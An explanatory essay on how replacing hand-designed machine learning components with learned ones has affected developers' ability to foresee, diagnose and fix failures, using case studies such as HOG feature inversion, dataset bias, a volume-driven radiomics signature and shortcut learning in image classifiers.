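# Precedents of replacing hand-designed machine learning components with learned ones

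## What was replaced, and how a loss of foresight or repair would show

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out every rule. To make a spam filter, developers collect thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. A fitting procedure then adjusts numbers inside the filter, called weights, until the filter classifies most of the messages as people did. Many current systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units connected by such weights.

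People still have to decide which messages to use, what to measure in each, and what counts as a good verdict before the fitting can start. Each part that someone or something must specify is a component. A substitution replaces a hand-written component with the product of training, which adjusts weights to fit data, or of automated search, which generates many candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Developers have made one substitution after another since about 2010.

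| Component | What it means to write it | What it means to train or search for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the examples the system learns from | People write rules for which documents or images to keep | A trained classifier scores each candidate, and developers keep the high scorers |
| Features: measurements of the input | An engineer writes a formula, for instance for edge directions in an image patch | A network acquires its own measurements in training |
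| Architecture: the layout of a network's layers and connections | A researcher draws the layout | A program tries many layouts and keeps those that score best |
| Hyperparameters: settings fixed before training, such as the size of each correction to the weights | A developer picks values from experience and trial | A program tries values and keeps the best |
| Objective: the quantity that training pushes up or down | People write a formula or program that scores behaviour | A second network, trained on human judgments, supplies the score |
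| Training algorithm: the procedure that corrects the weights | A researcher derives the correction rule | A search, or another training run, produces the rule |

Everything in the right-hand column still depends on human design choices. People design the process that produces the component instead of the component itself, for example by choosing the layouts that the search may try or the people whose judgments train the scoring network.

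### Clune's claim

In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune described a general pattern in machine learning, in which "hand-designed solutions eventually are replaced by more effective, learned solutions". Researchers first try to program a whole system. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some components and train the system to combine them. Once they have enough data and computing power, they train the whole system.

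Clune's clearest example is computer vision. Programs written entirely by hand worked badly. Researchers then trained classifiers on hand-designed features such as HOG and SIFT, two sets of formulas for describing image patches, and from 2012 they used networks that learned the features as well. Clune saw the same shift under way in architectures, hyperparameters and training algorithms, and listed more than fifty other building blocks that might also come to be learned. Clune's extrapolation of this trend to AI that designs AI is now also a business plan. Clune co-founded the company Recursive in January 2026, according to the *Jeff Clune CV*, and Pulse 2.0 reported in *Recursive* that the company cites the same trend.

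Taken strictly, this is a claim about performance and generality. The word "eventually" also makes it hard to refute, since a defender can always say that a component people still write by hand will be replaced later. Clune grants that hand-built systems will often be more useful in the near term, and that people who already know how to build something good enough should build it.

Clune is much less optimistic about control. People who assemble a machine piece by piece understand roughly what each piece does and why, whereas an automated process is more likely to leave its developers with a very large black box. Clune adds that AI systems routinely surprise researchers with the strategies they find for a given objective. But Clune also notes that existing networks are already so hard to understand that some extra opacity may make no difference, and that a hand-assembled machine with dozens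 of interacting modules would be very hard to debug too.

All of this is reasoning about what to expect. We need observations to determine whether developers actually foresaw fewer failures after a substitution, or took longer to fix them.

### What one would have to observe

"Control" covers several abilities, and a team can have some without the others. Anticipation means foreseeing a failure before release, diagnosis means finding its cause once somebody has seen it, and repair means removing it without causing other failures. For example, a team may remove a failure by retraining the model on fresh data without ever learning the cause. A team may also know exactly what is wrong but have no way to fix it.

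The best evidence that developers anticipated a failure is a dated record from before release that describes it, such as a test, a warning in a design document, or a published paper. Without one, it helps to know who found the failure and how long after release. The developers at least knew where to look if their own tests caught it within an hour, and probably did not if a journalist found it three years later.

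How long a failure takes to detect depends heavily on its kind, though. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 high-severity incidents from three months of running large language models at Microsoft. Automatic monitoring caught about 74% of them. These were mostly failures that produce an explicit error, and the generic server error code 500 appeared in roughly three quarters of the incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) covers 36 publicly documented incidents that were more varied. In 19 of them no alert fired, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Infrastructure failures took minutes to hours to detect, while failures in another class took months.

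Neither collection is a random sample of AI failures, so the percentages can't be generalized to all such failures. The contrast still matters when comparing old and new components, because a learned component can fail while the service around it keeps returning answers that look valid. Comparing detection times for these silent failures with those for crashes would therefore be misleading.

It is also somewhat unclear when to start measuring detection time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organisations try to minimise the mean time to detection, and notes that harms without a clear onset may take longer to detect. For a flaw present since the system's release, the release date is the sensible starting point because there is no later onset.

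The measure for diagnosis is the time from the first report of a failure to an explanation that lets engineers predict when it will happen again. Practitioners seem to struggle most with this step. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that isolating the root cause was the most frequently reported difficulty. It was raised in 31 sources, and few offered direct help. The paper recommends testing diagnosis by fault injection, in which engineers deliberately corrupt some data or break a known part, then measure whether and how fast the monitoring system traces the problem back to it. The engineers know the true cause in these tests, which they almost never do with a natural failure. But only nine of the sources evaluated a monitoring method in live production, so good numbers are scarce.

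Naveed and colleagues also distinguish the model from the system around it. The model is often a small part of a production system, and data pipelines, configuration and connecting code account for much of the operational risk. A failure just after a substitution may therefore be unrelated to the new component.

Measuring repair requires at least the time taken to remove the fault and a check on whether the failure came back. Repair is easy to confuse with mitigation, which only stops the damage. About 28% of the Microsoft incidents required a hotfix, an urgent change to the software; operators ended many of the others by rerouting traffic, rebalancing machines or adding capacity. Those steps restore the service but may well leave the underlying fault in place. Naveed and colleagues therefore want evaluations of a response to record whether the failure recurs and whether the response has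 unintended effects elsewhere, as well as recovery time. They found that automated responses consist mainly of retraining and guardrails, which block unwanted outputs, and that both usually run as predefined actions without anyone establishing the cause.

### Why before and after are hard to compare

Comparing these measures for the years before and after a substitution would not isolate its effect, because almost everything else changed as well.

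Scrutiny is the best documented of these changes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before. The database relies largely on news coverage, and Daniel Atherton, who works on it, told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media attention. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident is counted only if someone detects the harm, recognises it as an AI failure, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. A change at any of these stages changes the count, even if the systems fail as often as before.

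Epidemiologists call this problem surveillance bias. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) defines it as a difference in a condition's frequency caused by changes in detection rather than by a difference in risk. For example, one study described in *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, found higher infection rates where the audits were better. AI companies' published figures have the same defect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that firms that invest more in detection find more violations.

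Measured infection rates can also rise because hospitals start treating a different mix of patients. Similarly, developers gave learned components jobs that few people would have attempted with engineered ones, and used them in larger systems with many more users. These changes would cause more failures, and stranger ones, even if developers' foresight had stayed the same.

By contrast, better diagnostic tools can hide an increase in difficulty. If engineers in 2026 take as long to trace a fault in a network as their predecessors took with a formula, learned components could be no harder to diagnose, or they could be much harder and the tools have made up the difference.

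Some failures of older components went unrecorded because nobody looked for them. *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* states, "No report does not equal no occurrence", and asks that every report specify what its authors monitored. Developers of older components rarely recorded what they monitored, so a clean record may only mean that nobody ran the test. Where the old component is still in use, the best remedy is to put it through the tests later devised for its successor.

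An invented example shows how far the reports can mislead. A company sorts customers' photographs, first with engineered features and later with learned ones. In the early years, a couple of staff testers find a fifth of the ways the system fails. By the time the new system is in use, outside researchers and annoyed customers are looking too, and together they all find three quarters of the ways it fails.

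| | Engineered features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure that exist | 50 | 40 |
| Kinds the developers predicted in writing | 10 (20%) | 12 (30%) |
| Kinds that anyone found and reported | 10 | 30 |
| Reported kinds that nobody had predicted | 8 | 21 |

The new system has fewer faults than the old one, and its developers foresaw a larger share of them, even though reports have tripled and unpleasant surprises have risen from 8 to 21.

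Using the share of reported failures that the developers had predicted, instead of the count, works only if testers are as likely to find an unexpected failure as an expected one. That is true in the table, so the reported shares, 2 of 10 before and 9 of 30 after, match the true 20% and 30%. If the early testers had checked only the dangers already on the developers' list, and found all ten, the share would have dropped from 100% to 30%, wrongly suggesting that foresight had collapsed. The top row of the table would settle the question, but nobody has those figures in real life.

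### Opaque searches and opaque results

A component is legible if a competent person can read it and reason about it. Legibility is a property of the finished component, however it was produced. The usual rule for training a neural network fits on a page, but it produces a mass of weights that nobody can read. An automated search discards many thousands of candidates, more than anyone could follow, but its result may be a ten-line program.

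AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for programs, produced a rule for assigning work to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule gained an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also cited the rule's readable code as an advantage, because engineers can debug it and predict its behaviour. This is the developer's own assessment, published without figures on debugging or prediction.

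Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested a similar claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. They studied programs that FunSearch, an earlier search system of the same type, had found for a packing problem in which items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity, using as few bins as possible. One program, for items of size 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150, is a list of if-then conditions. In effect, it puts an item in a bin if that leaves a gap of 7 or less, and otherwise uses the first bin that would keep more than 21 free. It avoids gaps in between because no item smaller than 20 will arrive to fill them. Someone who understands this can also predict where the rule should do badly. It holds space open for later items, so it should do worse when few are coming, and with fewer than about 90 items it does lose to the standard method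 of choosing the fullest bin that fits.

Another of the programs, written for a different distribution of item sizes, is just as short but much harder to understand. One line subtracts the score of the neighbouring bin in the list from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez made sense of the program only by comparing its choices, item by item, with those of an older rule, much as they would have studied a neural network. They found that it behaves as though it had a threshold of about 20, which appears nowhere in the code. They consider a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, and by that standard this program is not interpretable, even though its code can be read. Their own rule, which has two adjustable numbers, slightly outperformed both programs.

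A result can also be surprising without being opaque. Google DeepMind (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing an AlphaEvolve circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the company's next generation of AI chips. Engineers can check a circuit against its specification even if none of them would have designed it that way. Automated design may also surprise people less often than they expect. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), AI agents designed machine learning methods, and where they matched or beat the best human results, 88% of the design choices in their best methods had already appeared in human work. Developers know something about how familiar parts fail. But each of those methods combined the predictions of several models, so anyone tracing an error has more to search through.

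When a learned component is opaque, developers can sometimes make a legible copy. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) starts from a neural network that schedules computing jobs, which it describes as difficult to interpret and hard to patch. The researchers trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to imitate the network, and then adjusted the tree on unusual cases. The tuned tree outperformed the network, especially on large jobs. However, the researchers relied on heuristic scheduling rules to determine the right schedule in those unusual cases, and they acknowledge that this may limit the tuning.

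## Engineered image features and the failures they hid

Before 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs computed hand-designed features and passed them to a trained classifier. Developers could read the formula for each feature. If that were enough to let them foresee and fix failures, these systems should have had few failures that developers couldn't explain.

### How HOG describes an image

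The standard formula for finding objects was the histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005 for detecting pedestrians. It measures how strongly brightness changes, and in which direction, within a small square of the image called a cell. A real cell usually has 8 by 8 pixels, but an invented one with four is enough to follow the arithmetic. The cell is the middle of this patch, where 0 is black and 255 is white:

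| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Row 2 | 20 | **20** | **60** | 60 |
| Row 3 | 20 | **20** | **60** | 60 |
| Row 4 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 |

The program first computes a gradient for each pixel in the cell. It subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right, and the brightness of the pixel above from that of the pixel below. Both upper pixels have a horizontal difference of 40 and a vertical difference of 0, so their gradient has strength 40 and direction 0°. Both lower pixels have a horizontal difference of 40 and a vertical difference of 30, so their gradient has strength √(40² + 30²) = 50 and a direction of about 37°.

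Next, the program sorts the gradients into nine orientation bins of 20° each, which together cover 0° to 180°. Each pixel adds its strength to the bin for its direction. The first bin gets 40 + 40 = 80, the second gets 50 + 50 = 100, and the other seven stay at zero. (Full HOG splits each contribution between neighbouring bins, so that a slight rotation doesn't make the numbers jump.)

The last step is block normalisation. The program groups cells into overlapping two-by-two blocks and divides each of the 36 numbers in a block by their length, the square root of the sum of their squares. For the single cell above, the length is about 128 and the two numbers become 0.62 and 0.78. In half the light, the bins would hold 40 and 50 and the length would be 64, so the result would be the same.

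A reader can predict much of HOG's behaviour from these steps. Lighting should have little effect because the division evens out shadows, but the same division should also amplify faint edges in dark corners. A classifier can't use colour or an edge's exact position within a cell, because HOG doesn't record either.

To find pedestrians, the detector examines a window of 64 by 128 pixels, which yields 105 blocks and 3,780 numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the products, and reports a person if the sum passes a threshold. The detector repeats this calculation for windows all over the image and at several sizes. The weights usually come from a linear support vector machine, which separates examples of people from other examples by as wide a margin as possible. Each weight has a plain meaning, such as favoring near-vertical edges at shoulder height,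 but the result depends on all 3,780 weights together.

To label whole photographs, researchers often used SIFT descriptors. Each one resembles a small HOG grid around one point in the image, with 16 cells of 8 directions each, or 128 numbers. One photograph yields hundreds or thousands of them. The Fisher vector, which researchers later compared directly with a neural network, pools them into a single list. Developers first fit a set of bell-shaped clusters to descriptors from many photographs, so even this "engineered" pipeline had a learned part. For each cluster, a program then computes how far a new photograph's descriptors lie from the cluster's centre on average, and how their spread differs from the cluster's. With 256 clusters and descriptors compressed to 64 numbers, both common choices, the list has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 entries.

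### Sea water that looks like a car

*HOGgles* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2013) begins with a detector that labeled a patch of sea water as a car, with a high score. The detector combined a HOG template for the whole object with templates for parts whose positions could vary. According to the paper, researchers often couldn't explain such failures. Some blamed the features, others the training images or the learning algorithm, and each explanation called for a different fix.

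To find out, the team tried to turn HOG measurements back into pictures. No exact inverse exists, because many images give the same measurements. They therefore used about a million image patches to train a dictionary of roughly a thousand pairs, each made up of a small picture and its HOG counterpart. Given new measurements, the program finds a few HOG counterparts whose weighted sum matches them, then adds up the corresponding pictures with the same weights.

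Some results were expected from the formula. In a photograph of a man in a dark room, the reconstruction showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair that people can't normally see. The false alarms were more surprising. The detectors had mistaken buses for chairs and cherries for people. These mistakes look absurd in the photographs, but in the reconstructions the patches do look like chairs and people.

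This matters for repair because the classifier receives only the HOG values. If a patch of water and a car produce the same values, every classifier must give them the same score, however many examples it has learned from. If the values are nearly identical, a better classifier might improve the results a little. To see how much, Vondrick and colleagues had people classify the windows themselves. They took about 5,000 of the detector's top-scoring windows per category, roughly a fifth of which contained the object, and 25 people judged each reconstruction. The scores below are average precision, which is 1 if every true object ranks above every false alarm and would be about 0.2 for a random ranking here.

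| Object | Detector using HOG | People viewing the HOG reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Cat | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Car | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Person | 0.79 | 0.69 |

For chairs, the team also showed people the original photographs, and the score rose to 0.96. Replacing the learning algorithm with human judgment closed only 0.12 of the 0.45 gap between the detector and people who saw the photographs. Most of the remaining gap is presumably due to information lost in HOG. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that neither a better learning algorithm nor a bigger dataset was likely to remove these false alarms.

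That seems right for chairs but is less clear for cats, which people recognized much better than the detector did from the same features. Human performance isn't a perfect upper limit either, since the detector beat people on cars and persons. The researchers suspect that humans see people too readily in abstract drawings. The reconstructions also lose fine detail, so the human judges may have had less information than the detector.

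This explanation came from inverting the features, not from reading the formula, which Dalal and Triggs had published eight years earlier. The inversion method needs only pairs of patches and feature values, so it also works for features that nobody can interpret. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, a longer version of the study, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues also applied the method to a neural network and got blurry but recognisable pictures.

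The diagnosis also weakened the case for keeping HOG, because the convenient repairs, more data and better training, were unlikely to help. The longer version of the paper credits recent progress in object recognition to learning with richer features. So developers fixed this class of failure by replacing HOG.

### Detectors that worked on one collection of photographs

A detector with perfectly good features can still pick up the wrong rule from its examples. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained classifiers on each of six well-known image collections and tested them on all six. For detection, which means locating the object, they used HOG with a linear support vector machine. For classification, which means deciding whether the object is anywhere in the picture, they used another standard method of the time, which counts how often typical local patterns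 occur. Scores are average precision as a percentage:

| Task | Tested on the same collection | Tested on the other five | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, classification | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |
| Car, detection | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38% |
| Person, classification | 43.7 | 23.4 | 46% |
| Person, detection | 71.1 | 45.6 | 36% |

The paper reports a 48% loss for car detection, but its own averages give 38%. The losses varied a lot between collections. A car detector trained on Caltech-101, an older and easy collection, fell from 100 to 22.2, while one trained on PASCAL, the collection used in the field's main competition, fell only from 62.1 to 59.4. That small loss overstates how well the PASCAL detector worked on other collections, because most of them had easier test pictures. Car detectors trained on other collections averaged 34.6 on PASCAL's test images. Each test run included only 10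 examples of the object for detection and 50 for classification, so small differences in the table mean little, but the overall drop is too large to dismiss.

The collections differed in ways their makers had not intended. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to tell which of twelve collections a photograph came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Even when the pictures were cropped to show only a car, a classifier could tell which of five collections they came from 61% of the time. ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side.

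The paper also describes what is now called a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training and test data but fails when an accidental regularity in those data disappears. Nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, so a classifier might learn to recognise the water instead. The paper proposes adding many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats, but Torralba and Efros did not run that test, which would have needed a huge amount of labelled data. They also found virtually no published work that trained on one collection and tested on another, a simple experiment that could have allowed researchers to anticipate these failures.

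Adding data from other collections was an inefficient way to correct dataset bias. For detecting cars in PASCAL pictures, an example from another collection, LabelMe, was worth about 0.26 of a PASCAL example. Torralba and Efros estimated that a modest improvement would take some 50,000 LabelMe examples. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) tried changing the training instead. Their model learns separate weights for each collection's quirks and one set of weights shared by all the collections, in the hope that the shared weights describe the visual world in general.

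### A tumour signature that mostly measured size

In radiomics, researchers compute hundreds of engineered features from the tumour region of a medical scan and use them to predict outcomes such as survival. Hugo Aerts and colleagues published the field's best-known example in 2014. They started with 440 features and kept the 100 that changed least between repeat scans and between different doctors' outlines of the same tumour. They then took the best predictor from each of four groups of these features (intensity, shape, texture, and measurements made after filtering the image) and fitted the resulting four-feature signature to data from 422 lung cancer patients.

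The signature then passed a series of external tests. Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, count three outside groups of patients in the original work and three more in later studies. One of the later studies, *External validation of a prognostic CT-based radiomic signature* by Leijenaar, Carvalho and colleagues, tested it on 542 throat cancer patients. In the original external tests, the signature's concordance index was 0.65 to 0.69. This index is the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of survival, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

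Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, refitted the model and then randomly shuffled the voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of a scan. Shuffling destroys all texture but leaves the tumour's outline, and therefore its volume, unchanged. In head and neck cancer, the index was 0.64 with the real scans, with the shuffled scans and with tumour volume alone. Three of the four features correlated strongly with volume, at 0.76 to 0.99 according to Putz and Fietkau, and the features lost much of their predictive power when Welch and colleagues adjusted them for volume.

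The formula for the intensity feature, "energy", had shown from the start that it depends on the number of voxels, because it sums the squared intensities of all the voxels in the tumour. A tumour of 1,000 voxels, each with intensity 50, has an energy of 2.5 million. A tumour of the same tissue with 2,000 voxels has an energy of 5 million, and so does the original tumour if it is scanned in slices half as thick.

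The texture feature, "grey level nonuniformity", was meant to capture how varied the tumour tissue is. It counts the runs of adjacent voxels at each grey level, squares each count, adds the squares, and divides by the total number of runs. In a tumour twice as large with the same texture, every count roughly doubles, so the sum of squares quadruples while the number of runs doubles, and the result doubles.

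The selection procedure probably favoured volume, as Welch and colleagues suggest. Volume barely changes between repeat scans and predicts survival, so a search for stable, predictive features will tend to find proxies for volume. External validation couldn't expose the mistake, because large tumours are dangerous in every hospital. Each successful validation confirmed that the features predicted survival but didn't test why. Another group reported a strong correlation with volume in 2017, three years after publication, but the full explanation came only with Welch and colleagues' paper.

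Putz and Fietkau think the critique goes slightly too far. The original team had compared the signature with volume, and adding the signature to volume raised the index from 0.63 to 0.65, from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.65 to 0.68 in the three outside groups. Welch and colleagues also used different software from the original team, and the shape feature, compactness, predicted survival independently of volume. Volume probably accounts for most of the signature's success, but the signature adds a little predictive information of its own. Aerts co-authored the critique, and the original team had published much of its data, which made the re-examination far easier.

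### Readable formulas, unreadable totals

Once someone suspected that a feature depended on volume, a line of algebra could confirm it, which is an advantage over a trained network. The problem was also fairly straightforward to fix. In *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature*, Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) began with 1,160 features from kidney cancer scans and removed, step by step, those that were redundant, those that depended on slice thickness and those that tracked tumour size. The remaining features still separated patients with better and worse outcomes, though this was shown only in a single group of 183 patients.

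Removing the one suspicious formula would not have been enough, because a model could easily still have inferred tumour volume from other features. In *Machine learning helps identifying volume confounding effects*, over 80% of the features correlated strongly with other features, and nearly 30% correlated strongly with tumour volume.

A feature's value depends partly on factors outside its formula, such as the scanner. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026) describes a test of 93 features on five CT systems. On repeat scans with the same system, 97% of the features gave consistent values, but none did across the five systems. The review finds almost no radiomic tools in routine clinical use, despite about 19,000 publications, and attributes this more to weak validation and poor reproducibility than to the algorithms.

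With HOG, too, people could understand how each number was defined without understanding what thousands of them meant together. Researchers usually inspected HOG measurements as a diagram of small strokes that show the edge directions in each cell. Vondrick and colleagues showed these diagrams to computer vision PhD students at MIT and asked which of 20 kinds of object each one showed. The students were right 23% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. They recognised none of the sheep, although they could have calculated any single value in the diagrams by hand. Online workers with no special knowledge of HOG were right 38% of the time when they saw the reconstructed pictures instead.

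## Learned image features and the discovery of shortcuts, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could give five labels for each photograph, and it made an error if none of them was correct. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%. The runner-up, which used SIFT descriptors and Fisher vectors, had an error rate of 26.2%.

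The runner-up used measurements whose formulas people had written, while AlexNet learned its own from the pixels. Its first layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, they multiply the pixels by the weights and add up the products. A network with such layers is called a convolutional neural network, or CNN. Gradient descent trained the filter weights and the final classifier's weights at the same time. For each weight, this method works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

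Replacing hand-designed features with learned ones made it harder to know in advance what could affect a system's output. HOG uses only differences between pixels, so anyone who reads its formula can tell that adding the same brightness to every pixel won't affect the detector. Nobody could rule out much about AlexNet before training it, because its features depended on whatever reduced the error on the training pictures.

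### Why training favours an easy cue

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish shortcuts from ordinary overfitting, where a model does badly even on new pictures from the same collection as its training pictures. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on such pictures, because they contain the same accidental regularity, and fails only under harder conditions, such as real-world use.

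A small invented example shows how gradient descent can learn a shortcut. Each of four training pictures has two measurements. The first is +1 if there is a photographer's tag in the corner and −1 if there isn't. The second is +1 if a horse is facing right, −1 if it is facing left, and 0 if there is no horse. The label is +1 for a horse and −1 for anything else.

| Picture | Label | Tag | Direction | Label × tag | Label × direction |
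|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse facing right | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Horse facing left | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Car | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Sofa | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 4 | 0 |

Either measurement alone identifies the horses perfectly. But a simple classifier that starts with both weights at zero changes each weight in proportion to the total in the last row. The weight for the tag grows immediately, while the weight for direction stays at zero because the two horses' directions cancel out. A network with more layers can learn that either direction means a horse, but that takes longer.

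The tag also removes most of the training signal for learning anything else. With the usual error measure, the amount each picture changes the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the score in favour of the correct label. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0, and falls to 0.12 when m reaches 2 and 0.02 when it reaches 4. Pictures that the network already classifies confidently by their tag therefore teach it very little about horses. Pezeshki and colleagues called this effect gradient starvation in 2021. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) connects it with a 2020 proof by Shah and colleagues that, in a small network, the gradients for a simple cue are consistently larger than those for a complex one.

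Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, cite work by Hermann and colleagues in which models relied on easily extracted features over more predictive ones that were harder to extract. In their own experiments, Suhail and Sethi added a small white patch to training images, at a position that revealed the class. Their models were nearly perfect on test images with the patch and much worse on images without it, and larger training steps made the models more dependent on the patch.

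None of this requires learned features. The classifier in the table could just as well receive engineered ones.

### The source tag in the horse pictures

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of features comes from Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, and from a follow-up by much of the same team, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They tested a Fisher vector model and a CNN on the same pictures from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC. Scores are average precision as a percentage:

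| Object | Fisher vector model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Chair | 51.92 | 51.04 |
| Mean of all 20 kinds | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The network scored far higher overall, but the two scored nearly the same on horses. From the scores alone, both seemed to have learned to recognise horses about equally well.

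To check this, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's score back to the pixels. The method works backwards from the score, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The result is a heatmap of the pixels that counted for or against the answer.

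For one horse picture, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was brightest in the bottom left corner, where the picture had a small source tag with a copyright notice. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and they came from the same online collection of horse photographs. Many of the others showed riding competitions, and in those the Fisher vector model relied on the hurdles.

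When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's score barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. These results are much stronger evidence than the heatmap, because only the tag had changed.

Researchers had used the collection as a standard benchmark for about eight years without noticing the tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues suppose that people who checked the pictures looked at the animals. The SIFT formula was public, but it didn't help researchers notice the problem because it processes a tag like any other pattern of edges.

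Torralba and Efros had warned in 2011 that a boat classifier might really be recognising water. It took another four years and a new tool to find this type of failure in an actual model. In the boat pictures, the Fisher vector model's heatmaps were brightest on the water, and the boats themselves often counted against the label "boat" because they covered the water. The model labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

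The network also used a shortcut created by the researchers' own preparation program. The network needed square pictures, so the program filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue bands above and below the picture, and the network learned to treat them as evidence for an aeroplane. The team missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by eye. They found it only when they used a program to group similar heatmaps, up to four years after the 2015 study that used the network.

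Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this finding by changing the filling. Every alternative to repeated edge pixels lowered the average score for aeroplane pictures, and random noise lowered it most. On pictures without an aeroplane, plain sky-blue bands raised the aeroplane score. However, the network did not depend mainly on the bands, and its heatmaps were still concentrated on the aeroplanes. They left it to future versions of the model to fix the problem by preparing the images differently and retraining.

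The network's better behaviour cannot be credited entirely to learned features, because the two models also had different training data. The Fisher vector model had learned only from the small 2007 collection. The network had first trained on the much larger ImageNet, which includes zebras and a category for sorrel horses, and then on PASCAL's 2012 pictures. The Fisher vector model also computed separate measurements for eight areas of the picture, which made it easy to give a large weight to something that always appears near the bottom. If both models had trained on the same pictures, they might have differed less in how much they relied on the tag.

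### What heatmaps miss

Bach and colleagues also measured how much each model used the surroundings of an object. PASCAL supplies a box around every object, so they defined an outside-inside relevance ratio, which divides the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside and counts only relevance in favour of the answer. Suppose 1,000 pixels inside the box have a total relevance of 6, and 4,000 pixels outside have a total of 12. The averages are 0.006 and 0.003, so the ratio is 0.5, which suggests a focus on the object even though two thirds of the relevance lies outside the box.

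The Fisher vector model generally had higher ratios than the network, with the highest for boats and aeroplanes. But a low ratio doesn't prove that a model has learned the right thing. The Fisher vector model scored low on sheep because it relied on the texture of the wool, which is inside the box, and made little use of the animal's outline. The network had one of its lowest ratios for aeroplanes, the category with the padding shortcut. The boxes are also crude. For example, the box around a climbing aeroplane contains a lot of sky.

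Heatmaps do contain information about a model. When Bach and colleagues disturbed the regions that the Fisher vector heatmaps ranked highest, the model's score fell faster than when they disturbed regions in random order. But a heatmap only shows where the evidence is, so someone still has to work out what the model measures there. A cue spread over the whole picture, such as sharpness, also has no specific location to highlight.

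### Texture or shape

Many researchers believed that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, much as people seem to do. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used an automatic method to make 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one image with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They then had people and four networks classify each picture into one of 16 categories.

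| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. If a network gave 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 others, its shape score would be 20/80, or 25%. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

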